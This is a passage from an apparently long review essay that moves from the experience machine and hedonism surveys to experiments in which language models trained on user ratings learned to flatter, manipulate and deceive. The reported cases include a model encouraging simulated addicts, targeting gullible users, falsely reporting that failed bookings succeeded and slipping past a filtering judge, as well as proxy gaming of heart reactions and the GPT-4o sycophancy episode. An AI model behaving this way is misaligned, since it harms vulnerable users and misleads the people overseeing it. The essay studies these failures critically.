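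In his 2014 experiments, Weijers removed the possible distortions one at a time. Acceptance of the machine rose by 16 percentage points when he revised the story, by another 12 when students chose for a stranger instead of themselves, and by 12 more when the stranger had already spent half his life in a machine. After these changes, 45% still chose reality. Together with the 32% who chose reality without their family or friends, this suggests that between a third and a half of people prefer reality even when they have little else to gain from it. The range is rough because the figures come from students and online workers who answered different questions. Some people may also have chosen the machine out of pity, since the stranger's real life had been much less enjoyable than his life in the machine.

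Philosophers may not be better judges. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality gave reasons that ignored or added to the story, compared with 39% of other people. Some said they could not leave a husband and son. The philosophers' answers to different versions were only slightly more consistent than those of people without training, and most of the philosophers had probably learned from textbooks that the right answer is to refuse.

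About half of respondents accepted the pill, which is the closest of these cases to a drug or an electrode. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a separate thought experiment, because the choice is between pleasure and having appropriate feelings, rather than between pleasure and reality as with the machine. The pill is therefore a poor test of Nozick's argument but a better guide than the machine to what people think of engineered bliss.

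A person's current mood may also affect their answer. In the 2018 survey, people who had often felt depressed in the past week were more likely to say they would enter the machine, as were people interested in virtual reality. Weijers tested many possible predictors without correcting for multiple comparisons, so both findings could be due to chance.

### Explaining the intuition away

Hedonists can accept that people recoil from the machine and argue that people would have this reaction even if only pleasure were good for us.

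Matthew Silverstein argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, including those that seem unrelated to it. In ordinary life, people with real friends and accomplishments tend to be happier than people who deceive themselves, so desiring the real thing usually leads to pleasure. The machine is an exception, but the desire persists when people consider it, just as someone who has learned to avoid food that smells rotten may refuse a smelly but harmless cheese.

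In *Is The Experience Machine Fatal to a Utilitarian Conception of Justice?*, Geist (2024) says that Roger Crisp uses the *paradox of hedonism* to explain Nozick's first reason. The paradox is that people who aim directly at pleasure seldom get much of it. People who want to climb a mountain enjoy climbing more than people who only want the enjoyment, so it is useful to have desires that aren't about experience.

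Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgement interferes with our intuitions about the machine. Someone who writes a real novel or makes a real scientific discovery contributes something to the world, which a person in a tank does not. We may admire the first life more and mistake that admiration for a judgement that the life was better for the person who lived it. Survey answers give this some support, since Weijers's students mentioned responsibilities to others even though Nozick had stipulated that nobody would need their help.

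These explanations are most convincing together. If people are attached to their families, wary of machines, inclined to admire achievement and used to finding pleasure through real activities, most would refuse to enter the machine even if hedonism were true. Their refusal would therefore be weak evidence against hedonism.

Silverstein's explanation is the most vulnerable of the three. Its strong form requires that people are always motivated by pleasure, and the machine is an apparent counterexample, since most people turn down the more pleasant option. Silverstein has to attribute this to an unconscious desire for pleasure, which is hard to test. More generally, explaining where a desire came from doesn't show that its object is worthless. Evolution also gave people their attraction to pleasure, and hedonists don't treat that as a reason to doubt that pleasure is good. Even a completely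 successful debunking would only remove Nozick's argument against hedonism, without providing any new support for it. Geist, who defends theories on which only experience counts, still concedes that the machine gives a weak reason to reject them.

### Two lives that feel the same

Eden Lin's 2016 paper *How to Use the Experience Machine* uses the machine only to compare two lives. A's life and B's life feel exactly the same from beginning to end, but B's takes place in a machine. If A's life went better for A than B's did for B, hedonism is false, because a hedonist must rate the two equally. Nobody has to decide whether to plug in, so the comparison avoids bias from attachment to the status quo.

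Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, tested a version of the thought experiment on 81 online workers. He rewrote the story of Boris, who can choose reality or the machine, so that both lives would be equally long and happy. Of the 81, 73 said Boris should choose reality for his own sake. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

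Weijers and Nicholls object that reality is a "freebie" in this comparison. Geist puts the objection in a formula. Let p be the probability that only experience matters, x the value of the experiences, and y the value of living in reality if it does matter. The expected values of the two lives are:

- Machine: x
- Reality: x + (1 − p)y

The expected value of reality can never be lower than that of the machine. Suppose someone is 95% sure of hedonism, and y, the extra value of reality if hedonism is false, is 10. Reality then has an expected advantage of 0.5. Even a sensible person who is almost certain of hedonism should therefore choose reality, so the choice reveals very little about what they value.

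This is a serious problem for a survey that asks what Boris should choose, but less serious for Lin, whose premise is that A's life is better, not that it is the safer choice. Rowland also has some evidence against hedging, since most participants explained their answers by writing that reality matters in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes him for not letting people answer that the lives are equally good, but only one of the 73 participants wrote that it made no difference.

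The comparison of identical lives therefore gives a better reason to doubt hedonism than the original story does, but it establishes at most that reality counts for something. Rowland thinks many people hold that pleasure counts for more than reality, which would explain why far more of De Brigard's students stayed in the machine when their real life was in prison than when it was in Monaco. On that view, sufficiently intense and lasting bliss could be good for a person overall, even if they lost something of value.

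### Gradients of bliss

In 2021, Kimberly Inglis tested a scenario without a simulated world. She asked participants at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being attached to a machine that gave a constant heroin-like high, and asked whether they agreed that this was a good future that we should try to achieve. Only 5.3% agreed. A literal pleasure maximizer might produce something close to this, and people dislike it even more than Nozick's tank. The participants may, however, have been judging whether it is right to do this to everyone, or imagining that constant pleasure would become boring.

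The philosopher David Pearce, who wrote *The Hedonistic Imperative*, has a proposal that avoids much of this reaction. He wants to use biotechnology to raise the whole range of human moods instead of keeping everyone at the top. People would live on *gradients of bliss*, in which some experiences are still better than others but even the worst feel good. In an invented example, a person's moods run from −10 to 10 before treatment and from 20 to 40 after it. A quarrel might then lower their mood from 35 to 24, and making up might raise it again. They could still tell from the drop that something was wrong, and they would have a reason to put it right.

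Pearce argues that motivation depends on differences in mood, not on its absolute level. If he is right, people on gradients of bliss could still work, love particular people, notice danger and change their minds. Their friends and achievements would be real, so Nozick's three reasons for refusing would mostly not apply. This is the strongest case for engineered bliss, because people would give up little except suffering.

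One objection is that a milder signal may not do the same job, as the Scottish woman's worn hip suggests. Pearce could answer that a signal can be clear without hurting, but nobody has shown that humans can be built this way.

Nozick's demand for fitting emotions is harder to meet. A person whose mood dropped from 38 to 22 when their child died would be grieving in some sense, but they would still feel better than almost anyone does today. Many people would see this as a loss. A hedonist can reply that the extra pain doesn't help the child, and that the bereaved would often be grateful for any relief. About half of Hindriks and Douven's respondents were willing to take a pill that separates feelings from circumstances, so ordinary opinion doesn't settle the dispute.

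An optimizer that simply added up pleasure would also choose a steady mood of 40 over gradients between 20 and 40, because the steady mood scores higher. It would keep the variation only while it needed people to be motivated, and a machine that could feed and protect them might not need this for long. Anyone who wants Pearce's future would have to require responsiveness as well as pleasure.

### Good for a person, imposed on a person, and final

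What is good for someone, which is the subject of a theory of well-being, is a separate question from whether anyone may impose it on them. Most people agree that a smoker would be better off quitting, but few think this entitles a neighbour to lock the smoker up until the craving passes. Similarly, a hedonist can believe both that permanent bliss would be the best life for someone and that this person has a right to refuse it.

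Hedonistic utilitarians, who think the right action is whatever produces the most happiness, can't rely on a right to refuse. They can still point to the fear that forced treatment would cause, the likelihood that those in charge would make mistakes or abuse their power, and the people outside the machine who still need help. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a hedonistic utilitarian should usually stay out of the machine for this last reason. But these practical objections would weaken as a system became more reliable and could reach everyone at once, and in the end a strict utilitarian might have to accept forced treatment. People who find that unacceptable need to defend a right to refuse, because practical objections won't always be available.

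For Nozick, forcing someone into the machine would do a further wrong, because their own free choice is one of the things people want to be real. He still allowed that the machine might teach someone something or give pleasures that were acceptable in "limited doses". Critics of hedonism can therefore let a willing adult try it, and hedonists don't have to force it on an unwilling one. A survey can't replace either person's own choice, so if 68% of people would enter a machine, that doesn't give anyone permission to plug in the other 32%.

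Whether an irreversible choice is wise is different again, because it depends on how sure the person is and what they could still learn. Suppose someone is 80% confident that hedonism is true and has 40 years to live. The machine would add 10 points of pleasure a year. If hedonism is false, losing contact with reality would also cost 30 points a year, leaving them 20 points worse off each year. The numbers are invented, but the order of the results is instructive:

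- Entering now, for good: 0.8 × 400 − 0.2 × 800 = 160
- Waiting five years, learning whether hedonism is true and entering only if it is: 0.8 × 350 = 280
- Entering now and leaving after five years if hedonism turns out to be false: 0.8 × 400 − 0.2 × 100 = 300

Someone who is fairly sure of hedonism therefore has a good reason not to enter permanently today. Waiting is better only if they learn something. If they knew no more after five years and entered anyway, they would expect 140 points, slightly less than if they had entered at once.

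Philosophers are unlikely to settle whether hedonism is true within five years, but the same reasoning applies to someone who is certain that it is and unsure about the device. Stimulation might produce craving instead of pleasure, or the pleasure might fade. Trials could show within a few years whether either happens, and a convinced hedonist would lose a great deal by making an irreversible choice before then.

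The third option is best only if the person really can leave. A user who doesn't know they are in a machine can't decide to get out, so the brief return every two years in Nozick's first version is important. Even people who know may not want to leave. Half of De Brigard's students said they would stay when told their real life was in Monaco, and none of them had ever lived in a machine.

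## Experiments that train language models on people's reactions

Theorem 1 shows that an objective can favour altering people, but not that a trained system would learn to alter them. Researchers have tested whether language models learn this by rewarding them for how people, or simulations of people, react to the models' writing.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces replies, each reply gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely and replies like the low-scoring ones less likely. The process repeats with the adjusted model. To train on people's reactions, developers turn each reaction into a number, such as 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for none. Most people rarely rate replies, so developers often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict the reaction and use its predictions as scores. This procedure doesn't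 check why someone liked a reply, so if flattery gets more thumbs-ups than honest advice, training makes flattery more likely.

### Thumbs-ups from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, then trained the model on both. They used four settings:

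- **Therapy:** Users describe a temptation, such as drinking, gambling or theft, and give high ratings to a chatbot that encourages them.
- **Advice:** Users are unsure whether to try something harmful. Those who try it have a good experience, which can raise their later ratings.
- **Booking:** Users want a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or tickets, but the booking tool always fails. They can't see the failure and tend to give low ratings if the chatbot mentions it.
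- **Politics:** Users ask about a political issue in a way that reveals their opinion, and they like agreement.

The model learned harmful behaviour in all four settings within a few rounds. It told a fictional pharmacist with a lottery addiction that taking medication from work to sell was "more like a temporary loan", and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice. It stopped mentioning the risks of harmful choices and agreed with even the most extreme political views. When a booking failed, it said it had succeeded, ignored the failure, or suggested the user might not want to go after all.

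This result was not guaranteed, because training could strengthen a slightly more harmful reply only after the model had produced one by chance. Some of the learned behavior also carried over to other settings. For example, a model trained only to give advice consistently lied about bookings. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

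### When only 2% of users are exploitable

Many people would not reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom preferred honest help. The rest were exploitable, with profiles implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

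An invented example shows why such a small group matters. Suppose that most users rate honest advice 8 and harmful encouragement 2, while the exploitable 2% rate honest advice 4 and encouragement 9. The average ratings are:

- Honest advice for everyone: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 4 = 7.92
- Encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 9 = 2.14
- Encouragement for exploitable users only: 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × 9 = 8.02

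Targeting adds only 0.1 points, but it is the best policy if the model can tell the users apart. With a smaller group, the gain is smaller but still positive.

The model learned to target exploitable users even when nothing described them as gullible. In a follow-up with equal numbers of each kind of user, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for exploitable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles described gullibility. In another test, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only from how they continued. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

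Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. It recommended "a small hit" to a fictional man trying to stay off methamphetamine when his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot, but advised against it when the profile described him as open to other ways of coping. The model almost always justified such advice as good for the user. This doesn't establish that it intended to manipulate him, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at a reply.

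### Why the remedies sometimes backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data. But it did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests could have thought the problem was solved. Even without the safety data, the tests often failed to detect the harm. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's.

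The researchers also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge and remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried giving it a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. In a fourth version, they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These methods often helped, but none of the four was best in every setting.

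In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model learned to talk users out of booking. The judge often missed this subtler tactic, although the researchers had shown it the failed bookings and told it that hiding errors from the user was deceptive. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge recognized most harmful replies, but training on the borderline replies that passed the filter was enough to teach the model to produce harmful ones.

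### How realistic the simulated users are

These experiments show that a model can learn to exploit the people who rate it. They don't show how often this happens outside a simulation, where booking tools usually work and people who try something dangerous don't reliably enjoy it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge both differences but argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users reward harmful behaviour. Some users plausibly do, since people often like being agreed with and rate a conversation before its consequences are clear.

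The 2% result strengthens this reply, but the simulation is still unrealistic. The simulated users rated every conversation, and the researchers could choose the clearest successes and failures. Real ratings are sparse and noisy, so a company might collect too few from a small group for a model to learn to target it. But a popular chatbot has far more users than any of these simulations had.

Williams and colleagues did not experiment on real users, partly because encouraging people to take drugs would be unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. That study supports the general mechanism, but the stakes were much lower.

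### Heart reactions at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a model on the hearts that real users attached to replies from the company's chatbot. They chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether people would keep using the chatbot. A user whose share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This correlation is with continued use, which doesn't measure whether users were better off.

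Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a heart. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on one million examples, raising the share with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough of them to learn from. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They gave each version to a random group of users and compared the results over at least a million prompts per version.

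| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 1,000 hearts per million replies to about 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from about 1% to 19%, and it may be too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person can send many. The safety violation rates come from tests with prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, so they don't measure how often violations happen in ordinary conversations.

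The rise in goodbyes is an example of a model exploiting a proxy. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. In one conversation, the version with a weight of 0.1 answered a greeting by saying goodbye. The version with a weight of 0.3 kept saying goodbye to someone typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

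A company that wanted people to keep chatting is unlikely to have chosen this behaviour. Han and colleagues suggest that it could reduce engagement in the long run, and propose rewarding the model for hearts only when its reply also scores well for helpfulness.

Most of the other changes were in tone. Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but not noticeably longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so it could reward warmth much better than accuracy. Some users may well have enjoyed the warmer replies, but Han and colleagues didn't measure how people felt, and they report no manipulation like that in the therapy simulation. Their models also had competing rewards for helpfulness and safety, which the simulation lacked.

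### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, trained a language model on an explicit emotion score rather than an outward sign of approval such as a heart. A second language model plays a person with a personality, a problem and a hidden wish, such as receiving useful advice. After each reply from the model being trained, this second model updates the person's emotion score, from 0 to 100. The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100.

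This differs from real-time reward, which adds up every moment. A chatbot that kept someone gloomy for most of a conversation and then cheered them up would receive as much reward as one that kept them happy throughout, provided the score didn't fall to zero and end the conversation early. The chatbot's instructions were also to improve its friend's mood or bring the two of them closer, so the model did not arrive at this aim on its own.

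Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 such scenarios. These are the results for their best version, which wrote out its thoughts before each reply:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support (score out of 100) | 13.3 | 79.2 |
| Emotional-support conversations that failed | 76% | 9% |
| Casual conversation (score out of 100) | 37.8 | 62.1 |
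| Mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 70.4 | 68.6 |

The small model's emotional support score rose close to that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of mid-2025, which scored 82.4. The small model's other abilities changed little. However, the same kind of simulated user provided both the training reward and the test score, so much of the improvement could be skill at pleasing that simulation. A separate language-model judge also found gains in empathy and insight, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but no real people took part in the tests.

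Wang and colleagues also report that models trained without written reasoning tended to settle on generic reassurance such as "I'm here for you", and that with one training algorithm their performance collapsed late in training. Models scored lower when trained with users who were more reserved and harder to please, reaching only 66.4 with written reasoning and 19.8 without it, perhaps because the models received too little positive feedback to learn from.

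As training progressed, the model praised and empathized more, while advice remained rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move towards genuine empathy. They checked that the model wasn't earning higher scores by writing more, but it could still have earned them by telling people what they wanted to hear. Of the 500 simulated people, 66 wanted agreement that they were not at fault and 57 wanted sincere praise.

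### When the model can't tell who wants agreement

Those 123 people account for 24.6% of the training scenarios. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how such users affect a model by repeating this kind of training with different proportions of them, from none to 50%. They then gave the trained models 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

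Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters, meaning it told them they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Training without validation-seekers left this figure almost unchanged. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points, although the size of the effect varied between training runs.

More endorsement could mean that the model had become worse at recognizing fault, or that it recognized fault as well as before but agreed more readily. To separate these possibilities, let H be the share of not-at-fault posters whom the model endorses and F the share of at-fault posters. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. Zhang and colleagues calculated two quantities:

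- Discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Threshold for endorsing: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The original model endorsed 61% of not-at-fault posters, which gives d′ ≈ 0.69 and c ≈ 0.07. Increasing the share of validation-seeking users from zero to half lowered c by about 0.46, while d′ rose slightly. The model still distinguished at-fault from not-at-fault posters, but its threshold for endorsing either group was lower.

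Asking for honesty gave little protection. When at-fault posters asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, training still raised endorsement by 11 percentage points, compared with 13 without that request. Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy barely detected the change.

When the model could see during training what each user wanted, it endorsed at least 96% of validation-seekers, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other at-fault posters less than before. This resembles the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. A model may flatter susceptible users selectively if it can identify them, and otherwise flatter everyone a little more.

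This is good evidence that the mixture of users caused the change, because Zhang and colleagues varied it directly. It is weaker evidence about other models. A Llama model trained with 50% validation-seekers showed a similar effect, but a Llama run with none also became somewhat more agreeable. Five of six usable empathetic models released by other groups endorsed at-fault posters more than their original versions did, even when the posters asked for honesty. But those models differed from their originals in several ways, and a prediction Zhang and colleagues had registered for two of them held for only one. Zhang and colleagues also tried penalizing endorsement during training, but the results varied too much between runs to recommend it.

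Other recent work has tried to improve the reward itself. In *Echo-N1* (2025), a reward model that gave each empathetic reply a numerical score led to severe reward hacking, while yes-or-no rewards based on comparison with a reference answer were more robust. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward whose criteria change as a conversation develops. Using this reward raised scores on three benchmarks, but according to the paper's ethics statement, such a reward can make a model more persuasive as well as more supportive.

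### Gaze, mouse movements and brain signals

Some researchers want to replace ratings with signals that people give off without trying. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and webcam-estimated gaze of 59 online workers as they read chatbot replies. With these signals, predictions of which reply a person preferred were right 64% of the time, up from 55%. When the researchers used the predictions to train eight language models, the average gain in judged quality rose from 0.12 to 0.35.

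This training aims to produce answers people prefer rather than a feeling, but it could create a new proxy problem. Mouse movements were most informative for long replies, which people have to scroll through. A model rewarded for prompting such movements could learn to hold people's attention without making its answers more useful or enjoyable.

Brain signals have so far served narrower purposes. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained a simulated robot arm using electrical signals that the brain produces when a person notices an error. The arm moved objects about as well as one trained with a carefully designed reward. Avoiding errors is very different from maximizing pleasure, since a person can watch a robot make no mistakes without feeling any pleasure.

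*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes further by proposing to train general AI models on activity in brain regions involved in judging value. Heart rate, skin conductance and facial muscle activity could supplement the brain signals. The paper only proposes this system, but if someone built it, the reward might follow wanting more closely than liking.

### The distance from engineered bliss

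In Krueger and colleagues' terms, these experiments show that training can reveal an incentive to a learner, which can then pursue it. But most of the behaviour is feedback gaming. The simulated therapy users already liked encouragement, and the model learned to supply it without changing what they liked.

The advice setting is closer to the formal argument. The chatbot persuades someone to try something harmful, the person enjoys it, and their improved state can raise the next rating. The chatbot can therefore get a better score in two steps by altering the person, although Williams and colleagues built the enjoyment into the simulation. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no more harm than with one or two, but their training was unstable at that length. Better training methods could make slower forms of influence easier to learn.

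Of these experiments, RLVER has the objective that looks most like maximizing happiness. It gives its highest score when a simulated person ends a conversation in an excellent mood, which the best model already achieved in 42% of the emotional-support tests. The scale stops there, so a more intense feeling would not raise the score. How long the mood would last doesn't affect the score either, because the simulated person has no life after the conversation. The experiment therefore can't test tolerance or hedonic adaptation, which largely determine whether altering a person would produce more reward in the long run.

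The models in these experiments were also much weaker than today's best. A more capable model might identify susceptible users more accurately and influence them more subtly. But its good behaviour might also be harder to train away, and these results don't show which effect would be larger.

These language models could act only through words. To produce engineered bliss as Bostrom imagined it, a system would need a way to act directly on the brain and a reward that increased with the resulting pleasure.

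## Deployed chatbots and the people who use them

In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released a version of the chatbot's GPT-4o model that it had trained partly on users' ratings. The new version was so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update to ChatGPT added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users' ratings probably added to the sycophancy,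 because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

The updated ChatGPT model praised almost any idea, including impractical and harmful ones, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. A chatbot can win someone's approval by fuelling their anger without giving them any pleasure.

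OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, which it later described as the wrong decision.

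The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people used the chatbot, which are much the same reactions that the new training signal rewarded. A model that had learned to please people would therefore do well on it. The expert testers applied a different standard.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

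OpenAI's account is credible in outline, since a company has little reason to invent a mistake like this. It is less certain how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and reported no comparison in which only the ratings signal differed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. Meta's experiment with heart reactions is better evidence that such a signal can change a model's behaviour, because Meta directly varied the weight on that signal.

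### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

The GPT-4o episode shows how a model changed, but nobody measured the effect on its users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models classify the conversations and summarize the patterns.

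Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are untrue to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. They mostly measured the *potential* for this, because a transcript rarely reveals what someone really values. It can take three forms:

- **Reality distortion:** The conversation could give the person false beliefs. In a severe case, the chatbot confirms a delusion about a government plot.
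- **Value judgement distortion:** The person hands moral judgements to the chatbot, for instance by asking whether they are a good person.
- **Action distortion:** The person hands over decisions that depend on their values, such as whether to end a relationship and what to write to their partner.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two forms were rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three forms was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

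The chatbot rarely invented claims outright. More often, a person asked it to confirm something they already suspected, it did so emphatically, and the person built on the answer. Some people came to see ordinary coincidences as proof that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them.

In fewer conversations, the harm seemed to have already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, people had apparently adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In 0.018%, people had acted in ways that didn't fit their values. Several had sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot had written and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

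These rates are rough. The figures for actual harm are too low because many people who come to regret a chatbot's advice never return to the conversation to say so. The classifier also made mistakes. More than 95% of its labels were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A conversation with the potential for harm may also cause none. For example, someone who asks for help with a difficult message may get one that says exactly what they mean.

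### Ratings before and after regret

Sharma and colleagues then examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation. The share was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own, but it was still above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

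A rating records what a person thinks of a conversation when they rate it. Someone who regrets sending a message can give the conversation a low rating, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to, because they think they have learned something important. Ratings are therefore most useful for harms that people notice, and least useful for harms that change the beliefs they use to judge the conversation, as with Bob in the formal argument.

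The contrast between beliefs and actions comes partly from how the researchers identified each kind of harm. Regret was one of the main signs of a distorted action, so low ratings there are unsurprising. The main sign of a distorted belief was that the person acted on it, which requires no regret. The link to high ratings is also only a correlation. People chose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious reply. The pattern held across all the subjects people discussed, so a tendency to rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones doesn't fully explain it.

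High ratings need not lead to worse models if developers combine them with other standards. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies on 360 invented prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into disempowering answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not substantially change the share of such answers, so the reward model avoided the bias of raw ratings but did not correct the problem.

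### Flattery in personal conflicts

To find out whether flattery changes people, researchers have to decide at random who gets it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, did this after measuring how common flattery is. They tested 11 leading models and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The figure draws on three sets of material:

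- On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the action in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was 48% higher.
- On 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong, the models endorsed the author in 51% of cases.
- On 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act in 47% of cases.

The headline figure is close to the average of the three results, which suggests it is a gap in percentage points, not a ratio. The rates for general advice and harmful acts count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. For general advice, a typical model gave only 885 such replies, so most of its answers did neither.

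Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized what they had done. In the third, they talked with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives, and the chatbot either affirmed or criticized them. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

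| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right, affirmed compared with criticized | Willingness to repair, affirmed compared with criticized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

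Participants rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Many described flattering models as "objective" or "fair". Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its influence on their judgement.

This is strong evidence that the two kinds of reply have different effects, but the experiments had no neutral condition, so they don't show which kind caused the difference. Criticism may have made people more willing to apologize while flattery changed little. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a test with 1,099 people that is consistent with this explanation. Compared with a neutral chatbot, a flattering one did not make people blame the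 other person more or consider that person's perspective less after a single conversation.

It is also unclear how often the flattered participants were worse off. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions, not whether anyone apologized, and some people in the live chats may have been in the right. The experiments do show that people preferred the chatbot that left them less willing to make peace.

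### Advice that people followed

Chatbots can give good advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, a 2025 paper, experts ranked language models' answers above the most popular answers on Reddit, both overall and for effectiveness and warmth. But following good advice may not make a person feel better.

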